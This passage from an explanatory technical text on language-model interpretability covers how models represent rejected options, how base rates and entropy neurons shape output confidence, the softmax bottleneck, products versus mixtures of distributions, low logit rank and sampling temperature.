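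The probe's apparent success has a simpler explanation. Only two states were possible at the second step, one on each branch, so a decoder that can identify the state on the chosen branch can infer the other by elimination. A control that did this scored 0.818, better than the probe. The activations could therefore represent only the chosen path, and a decoder could still infer the state on the rejected one.

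Sion designed a controlled version to rule this out. The rejected branch now split into two equally long paths, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end, and the two graphs in each pair swapped which path had the reward. The model's choice and the candidate names stayed the same. In the main condition, the lines that differed came after the candidates in the prompt. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the candidates' activations were identical in both graphs. A decoder with access only to these activations and the model's choice must give the same answer for both graphs and be right for exactly one, so its accuracy can't exceed 0.5. A higher score would require information from the stream just before the answer.

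The probe scored 0.521, which is consistent with guessing (p = 0.18). From the same position, it could recover the first state on the chosen branch (0.886, with twelve candidates) and that branch's continuation (0.756). The vector may therefore hold more accessible information about the chosen branch than about the rejected one. Sion treats this difference as a hypothesis because the tests of the two branches were not fully matched.

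Even with these controls, a failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent. The probe's accuracy on the chosen branch's first state was only 0.394 with about 218 training graphs, but rose to 0.621 with 421, 0.752 with 852, and 0.886 with still more. Someone who had stopped at 218 graphs might have concluded that the model did not represent that state clearly. The 95 per cent interval for the rejected branch, 0.480 to 0.557, is also consistent with a small effect. When the differing lines came before the candidates in the prompt, so that the candidates' activations could differ too, accuracy rose to 0.703.

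The two studies are compatible. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found information about unused paths spread over an entire prompt, in models trained only to find paths. Sion looked at a general-purpose model only at the position where it was about to output a letter. A model could represent a rejected path at the positions where the prompt describes it and never copy that information to the position where it answers.

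### What survives when the model samples a token

Sampling reduces the final vector to one token. A choice among Llama's 128,256 tokens carries at most about 17 bits of information, whereas the vector has 4,096 numbers. As in the cheque example, a reader of the text can't tell how likely the other candidates were.

However, the activations behind the choice remain available to later positions, because attention heads compute keys and values from the residual stream at each position and the model stores them. The rhyme represented at Gemma-3-27B's line break is therefore still available while the model samples the words that follow. An unused alternative can also remain available, as long as some later head retrieves it.

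The order of the layers limits what later positions can read from earlier ones. A head in layer 20 can read only what earlier positions had in their streams before layer 20. If a result first appears in the output of layer 25, later positions can read it directly only from layer 26 onwards. Later positions can't read the last layer's output, which affects them only through the sampled token. That token enters at the first layer, so every layer can build on it.

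Continuous-thought models avoid this bottleneck. For part of their reasoning, they skip sampling and use the final vector at one position as the input to the first layer at the next. In a path-finding task, this vector could in principle carry both correct branches, while a sampled token can name only one point on one of them. A model probably needs special training to use such mixtures. When researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a blend of two countries' embeddings, its middle layers settled on one country. Even in a model trained this way, a probe that finds two branches in the vector could be reconstructing one of them by elimination. It would be stronger evidence if changing the unused branch's representation changed a later step.

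## How base rates, confidence and the output layer shape the final distribution

A remembered fact or a planned rhyme favours particular tokens. Other influences act whatever the text is about. Some make common tokens more likely and rare ones less likely, while others make the whole distribution more or less spread out. The output layer combines all of these influences into a single distribution, and its arithmetic affects which distributions the model can easily produce.

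### Base rates

With no text to go on, the best prediction for the next token is simply how common each token is. GPT-2 stores part of this base rate in a fixed vector. Its final LayerNorm ends by adding a learned vector b to the rescaled stream n, so the logit of token a is

z(a) = u(a)·n + u(a)·b

The second term is the same in every text. In GPT-2 small, it has a correlation of about 0.66 with the log of the token's frequency in a sample of 300,000 tokens. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi et al., 2023) reports a rank correlation of 0.78 with word frequencies in the training corpus.

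They also removed b from four sizes of GPT-2. The table shows each model's perplexity and how far its average prediction was from the corpus frequencies, measured by KL divergence. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would be as hard to predict.

| GPT-2 model | Distance from corpus frequencies: with b, without b | Perplexity: with b, without b |
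|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.14, 0.83 | 19.4, 65.9 |
| Medium | 0.14, 0.34 | 14.6, 21.3 |
| Large | 0.14, 0.17 | 12.7, 13.6 |
| XL | 0.14, 0.17 | 11.4, 12.1 |

Without the bias vector b, the small model gives rare words far too much probability. The two largest models still match the corpus frequencies closely without it, so most of their base rates must come from other components. The Llama and Qwen models have no such vector because RMSNorm doesn't add one.

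The fixed term can also make a lens look more accurate than it is, since a list of common tokens will often include the right one. In the test that compared the J-lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 small, the logit lens gave the model's own prediction a median rank of 43 at the first layer. Subtracting the fixed term worsened this rank to 910. The J-lens's rank worsened from 2,759 to 40,992, so it did worse than the logit lens both with and without the fixed term.

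A fixed term can't adapt to the text, but base rates should matter more when the text says little about what comes next. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons in the last layer that make this adjustment, and named them token-frequency neurons. Such a neuron adds a multiple c of each token's log frequency to its logit. If f(a) is the frequency of token a, the new probability is

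p′(a) ∝ p(a) × f(a)ᶜ

For example, if one token is 500 times as common as another, setting c to 0.2 multiplies the odds in its favour by about 3.5. A negative c favours rare tokens.

To find these neurons in Pythia-410M, the researchers set each last-layer neuron to its average activation and measured the change in the loss. They then repeated this while holding fixed the logits' component along the log-frequency direction. For a few neurons, much of the change in the loss disappeared. The model's predictions were generally closer to the base rates when it was less confident, and these neurons helped move the predictions toward those rates.

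One of the neurons unexpectedly moves the prediction towards the base rates by making common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely. Stolfo and colleagues infer that this happens because the rest of the model predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency warrants.

Rare tokens also seem to involve additional neurons. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) describes a group of especially influential neurons that are active for rare tokens but not for common ones. These neurons are scattered through the MLP layer and don't form a separate module.

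### Confidence

Entropy neurons change how spread out the distribution is while barely favouring any particular token. They have large output vectors but almost no direct effect on the logits. This was puzzling at first because training usually penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them probably does something useful.

Stolfo and colleagues found that these neurons write to directions that the unembedding maps to almost zero. GPT-2 small has about a dozen such directions out of 768. Writing along them adds almost nothing directly to any logit, but it increases the residual stream's norm. The final normalisation then divides the stream by a larger number, which shrinks all the logits together.

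Suppose, with invented numbers, that the residual stream vector has length 3 and the leading token's logit is 5 units above the next one's. An entropy neuron adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to the stream, in a direction the unembedding ignores. The new length is 5, so normalisation shrinks every logit to three-fifths of its former size. The gap between the top two tokens falls from 5 to 3 and the odds between them from 148:1 to 20:1, but the order of the tokens stays the same.

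To test this explanation, the researchers set neurons to their average activation, once with the normalisation scale free to change and once with it fixed. For randomly chosen neurons, fixing the scale made no significant difference. For entropy neurons, the change of scale accounted for about 80 per cent of the effect in GPT-2, LLaMA-2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40 per cent in Pythia and Gemma. Direct logit attribution with a fixed scale would miss this part of the effect.

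In GPT-2, shrinking the logits also gives base rates more weight. The final layer norm divides the residual stream vector by its scale before adding a bias, b. A larger scale therefore shrinks the part of each logit that depends on the text but leaves the fixed part, which comes from b, unchanged.

Entropy neurons act as a hedge against confident errors. One in GPT-2 small slightly raises the loss when the model predicts correctly, but prevents very large losses when it is confidently wrong. After "Mes" in one text, the model wrongly predicted "otherapy", and the neuron reduced the model's confidence. The same neuron responds strongly to repetition. On the second copy of a repeated 100-token passage, the model was much more confident. Holding the neuron at its earlier average reduced the entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is, by up to a further 70 per cent. Attention heads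 that continue repeated sequences help to activate the neuron. Copy suppression also restrains repetition, but by lowering the repeated token's own logit.

Later work supports the mechanism but leaves the neurons' importance less clear. Baroni and colleagues replaced the variable normalisation scale in GPT-2 medium with a constant. In this version, setting the three strongest entropy neurons to their average values no longer had any effect, as the explanation predicts. The modified model was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86 in the original. The researchers suspect that the loss of entropy neurons explains only part of this difference.

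*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether entropy neurons affect how a model resolves conflicts between stored facts and the text. It used prompts such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". In Phi-1.5, setting 12 entropy neurons to their average values changed 2.5 per cent of the answers that had matched neither the stored fact nor the prompt into copies of the false statement, compared with 0.3 per cent for random neurons. The effect on answers based on stored facts was very small, with 0.4 per cent changing to copies, compared with 0.2 per cent for random neurons.

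The researchers found larger shifts towards copying in Llama-3-8B, of up to 6.2 per cent. Rescaling can't explain these shifts, because the researchers always took the most probable token, and multiplying all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which token that is. The neurons must also have had some direct effect on the odds between particular tokens. These neurons may not be quite the same kind as GPT-2's entropy neurons, since they lack the large output vectors.

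Post-training often changes a model's confidence, but apparently not by changing its entropy neurons. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that base and post-trained models have largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties.

### Products and mixtures

Suppose a text begins "Add the" and might be either a recipe or a laboratory protocol. With only three possible next words, the two kinds of text might give these probabilities:

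| | sugar | acid | water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Protocol | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Equal mixture of the two | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Log-probabilities added | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Log-probabilities averaged | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

A mixture averages the probabilities, so sugar and acid are both more likely than water. Adding log-probabilities multiplies the probabilities, which gives 0.035 for sugar, 0.035 for acid and 0.0625 for water before rescaling. Water is then the most likely token, even though it is not the top prediction of either source, because neither source gives it a low probability.

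Whether to use a mixture or a product depends on how the sources are related. If the text is equally likely to be a recipe or a protocol, the mixture is correct, and predicting with the product instead would raise the average loss from 1.08 to 1.19. If both sources describe the same answer, as "Colosseum" and "country" do for Italy, a product makes sense because the answer has to satisfy both.

Even then, simple addition can count the base rate twice. If two independent clues each give a prediction that already includes the base rate, the correct combination is

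p(a | both) ∝ p(a | first) × p(a | second) / p(a)

A network that adds the two log-probabilities must therefore subtract the log of the base rate once. Otherwise, common tokens would be too likely. Stolfo and colleagues found this excess in Pythia, although it could have other causes.

Contributions to the logits add, so if one component contributes the recipe's log-probabilities and another contributes the protocol's, the output is proportional to the product of the two distributions. Attention has the same problem, because a head that gives equal weight to a recipe vector and a protocol vector averages their logits, which gives the result in the last row of the table.

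To output a mixture, the network needs a final vector that gives each token the logit

z(a) = log(w₁p₁(a) + w₂p₂(a))

or the same logits shifted by a constant. Here w₁ and w₂ are the probabilities of the two sources. The logarithm of a sum can't generally be split into one term for each source. In the example, the recipe favours sugar over water by 1.03 logits, while the protocol favours water by 1.61. Adding them puts water ahead by 0.58, but a mixture requires sugar to be ahead by 0.41. The protocol's low probability for sugar has to count for much less when the recipe makes sugar likely.

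The non-linear layers have to make this adjustment before the unembedding, but they don't need to calculate the formula separately for every token. For instance, a neuron that is active when the text could be either a recipe or a protocol could raise both "sugar" and "acid" by the right amount. The final layer can output (0.375, 0.375, 0.25) if an earlier layer has produced a suitable vector.

Mixing the probabilities and averaging the log-probabilities also give closer results when one source is much more likely. If the text has a 90 per cent chance of being a recipe, a mixture gives probabilities of 0.64, 0.12 and 0.25, while averaging the log-probabilities with the same weights gives 0.63, 0.08 and 0.29. A model that usually assigns most of the probability to one kind of text would therefore rarely need to compute an exact mixture.

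Real models show signs of both products and mixtures. Factual recall in Pythia, with its separate contributions to the logits, works much like a product. But when a prompt mixed examples of four tasks, Llama-3 70B gave nearly all the probability to the four correct answers. Adding the tasks' log-probabilities would have penalised each answer for being unlikely under the other three tasks, so the model must have done something closer to a mixture, though we can't tell how from the output. Averaging task vectors inside Llama-3 8B worked less well, perhaps because the averaging partly acted on logits.

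### The softmax bottleneck

A model can't always produce the right final vector. Its logits form a table with a row for every context and a column for every token. Each logit is the dot product of a context vector and a token vector, both with D numbers. The table's rank, the smallest number of rows needed to build all the others as weighted sums, is therefore at most D. For Llama-3.1-8B, the table has 128,256 columns but a rank of at most 4,096.

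Yang and colleagues named this limit the softmax bottleneck in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017). Turning logits into log-probabilities subtracts one number from each row, which can raise the rank by at most one. *Sigsoftmax* (2018) states that the limit applies when D is smaller than one less than the rank of the true log-probability table. The model must then give some contexts at least slightly wrong distributions. Yang and colleagues argued that the true rank is probably very high because language has an enormous number of contexts.

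The linear structure of concepts makes some distributions especially hard to produce. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) describes an example that Chang and McCallum generalised in 2022. If the vectors for king, queen, man and woman form an exact parallelogram, with queen minus king equal to woman minus man, then the odds of "queen" against "king" must equal the odds of "woman" against "man" in every context.

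A story about a king and a woman might continue "The first to speak was the". Ideally, "king" and "woman" would each have a probability of nearly one half. But if the output vectors for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" form an exact parallelogram, then whenever "woman" is much more likely than "man", "queen" is more likely than "king" by the same factor. No final vector can avoid this, however well the earlier layers represent the story. In real models the parallelogram is only approximate, so the prediction can come somewhat closer to the ideal.

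The limit is much less severe for the most likely token. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that two dimensions are enough to give the top token its correct probability in every context, whatever the size of the vocabulary. For example, if the token vectors are placed around a circle, any token can come first, because a final vector that points at one of them has a larger dot product with it than with any other. Making the final vector longer then increases that token's probability. The same paper cites later work that extends the result to some distributions over several leading tokens.

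Godey and Artzi argue that the narrow output layer matters more during training. After each prediction, the training signal consists of one error for every token in the vocabulary. These errors reach the rest of the network by passing back through the unembedding, which compresses them into D numbers. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models, this step reduced the signal's size by 95 to 99 per cent.

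To measure how much a narrow output layer slows training, researchers trained eight models with about 2 billion parameters and identical transformer layers, but restricted the output layer to between 32 and 4,096 dimensions. The widest model reached the narrowest model's final loss about 16 times as fast. Even going from 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions raised the average benchmark score by 0.55 points. A narrower output layer also limits which distributions the model can express and makes token vectors overlap more, and Liu and colleagues link this overlap to higher loss. The narrow layer's compression of the training signal may therefore account for only part of the slowdown.

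A second experiment isolates the training problem better. Each text was a single repeated token, so a transformer with suitable weights could predict it almost perfectly. A model with 576 dimensions learned to do this with a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens. With 131,072 tokens, it failed at every learning rate tested, even though each token appeared about 300 times in training.

### Mixing after the softmax

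Some models avoid the softmax bottleneck by forming a mixture at the output. Yang and colleagues proposed a mixture of softmaxes, which *Explicit Word Density Estimation for Language Modelling* (2024) writes as

p(a) = Σ πₖ × softmaxₖ(a)

The model computes several final vectors for the same context, turns each into a distribution, and averages the distributions with weights πₖ that depend on the context. One vector could favour "king" and another "woman", so the average could give both words high probability despite the parallelogram.

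Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, instead mix the usual distribution with one that covers only tokens already in the text:

p(a) = (1 − λ) × p_usual(a) + λ × p_copy(a)

The copying part weights each earlier position, much as an attention head does, and adds up the weights of positions that hold the same token. The model sets λ separately for each prediction. At 1.7 billion parameters, these models reached the final loss of ordinary models 1.25 to 2 times as fast, depending on the type of attention.

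The models with the added copying part also improved on tokens for which they hardly used copying, so their gains aren't good evidence that ordinary models suffer from being unable to mix distributions after the softmax. Godey and Artzi attribute most of the benefit to the copying part giving the training signal a second route, which bypasses the narrow output layer.

### Low rank over longer continuations

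The output layer guarantees a low rank only for next-token logits, not for logits across longer continuations. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) looked for similar structure in a larger table that includes these continuations. Each row is a beginning of a text, and each column pairs a possible continuation with a token that might follow it. Each entry is that token's logit after the beginning and the continuation together.

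The researchers measured how quickly the importance of successive components declines in a table of up to 10,000 beginnings and as many continuations. If the i-th component's size is proportional to 1/i^α, a fixed rank can achieve a given accuracy however large the table becomes when α is above one half, but the required rank grows with the table when α is below one half. OLMo-7B had an α of about 0.54, while an untrained OLMo-1B had 0.37, so the structure emerges during training.

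A value of 0.54 is only just above the threshold. By the researchers' formula, the bound on the approximation error shrinks as the rank to the power −0.036, so using ten times the rank reduces the bound by only about 8 per cent. "Approximately low rank" therefore means that the leading components capture a lot of the structure, not that a few of them capture nearly all of it.

Those components are still enough to generate text. The researchers expressed the logits for a target prompt as a weighted sum of the logits for other prompts. To generate 15 tokens, they then ran the model only on the other prompts, each followed by the tokens generated so far, and combined the logits with the same weights. The resulting predictions were closer to OLMo-1B's own than an earlier training checkpoint's predictions were. This held even when the other prompts were random jumbles of tokens, though the match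 was less close. To find the weights, the researchers had needed the model's logits for the target prompt with other continuations.

Weighted sums of logits correspond to products of probabilities, each raised to some power, so this result favours the product over the mixture for describing how predictions from different contexts are related. A follow-up, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), similarly describes much more structure in logits than in raw probabilities. But the experiment compares only outputs, so it doesn't show that the model combines separate predictions this way within a single run.

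Golowich and colleagues also prove that an exactly low-rank model is equivalent to a simple system with a hidden vector. Each new token multiplies the vector by a matrix, and the logits are a linear function of the result. The belief state of a hidden Markov model also changes by matrix multiplication, but the next-token probabilities, rather than the logits, are a linear function of that state, so the model's prediction is a mixture of the predictions from each hidden state. A transformer could use both forms, with a belief state in the middle layers that later layers convert into logits.

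### Temperature

Before sampling, a program can divide every logit by a number T, the temperature:

p(a) = exp(z(a)/T) / Σ exp(z(b)/T)

This raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/T. With the "money" concept in the cheque example, the logits of "bank", "office" and "river" were 4, 3 and 1:

| Temperature | bank | office | river |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
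| 2 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

Lowering the temperature makes the most likely token even more likely, and raising it makes the probabilities more equal. As the temperature approaches zero, the program almost always picks the most likely token. Changing the temperature never changes how the tokens rank by probability, and two tokens with equal logits stay equally likely.

Entropy neurons have an effect similar to temperature, but they act inside the model and by an amount that depends on the text. In GPT-2 they also leave the fixed base-rate term at full size, whereas temperature divides it along with everything else. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes an architecture in which the length of the residual stream sets the temperature directly. It stores the stream's direction and length separately and multiplies the logits by the length at the end, so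 the length is the inverse of the temperature.

Temperature also affects products and mixtures differently. Lowering it for two sources and then multiplying their predictions gives the same result as multiplying first and then lowering it. For a mixture, the order matters. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to the equal mixture of recipe and protocol gives water a probability of 0.18, while applying it to each source before mixing gives 0.11. So a program that lowers the temperature does more than make each possible kind of text more predictable.

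The logits are divided by the temperature after the last layer, so temperature changes nothing in the residual stream at that position. A probe or lens gives the same reading at any temperature, and every concept contributes the same amount to the logits before the division. Temperature can affect later positions only through the sampled token.
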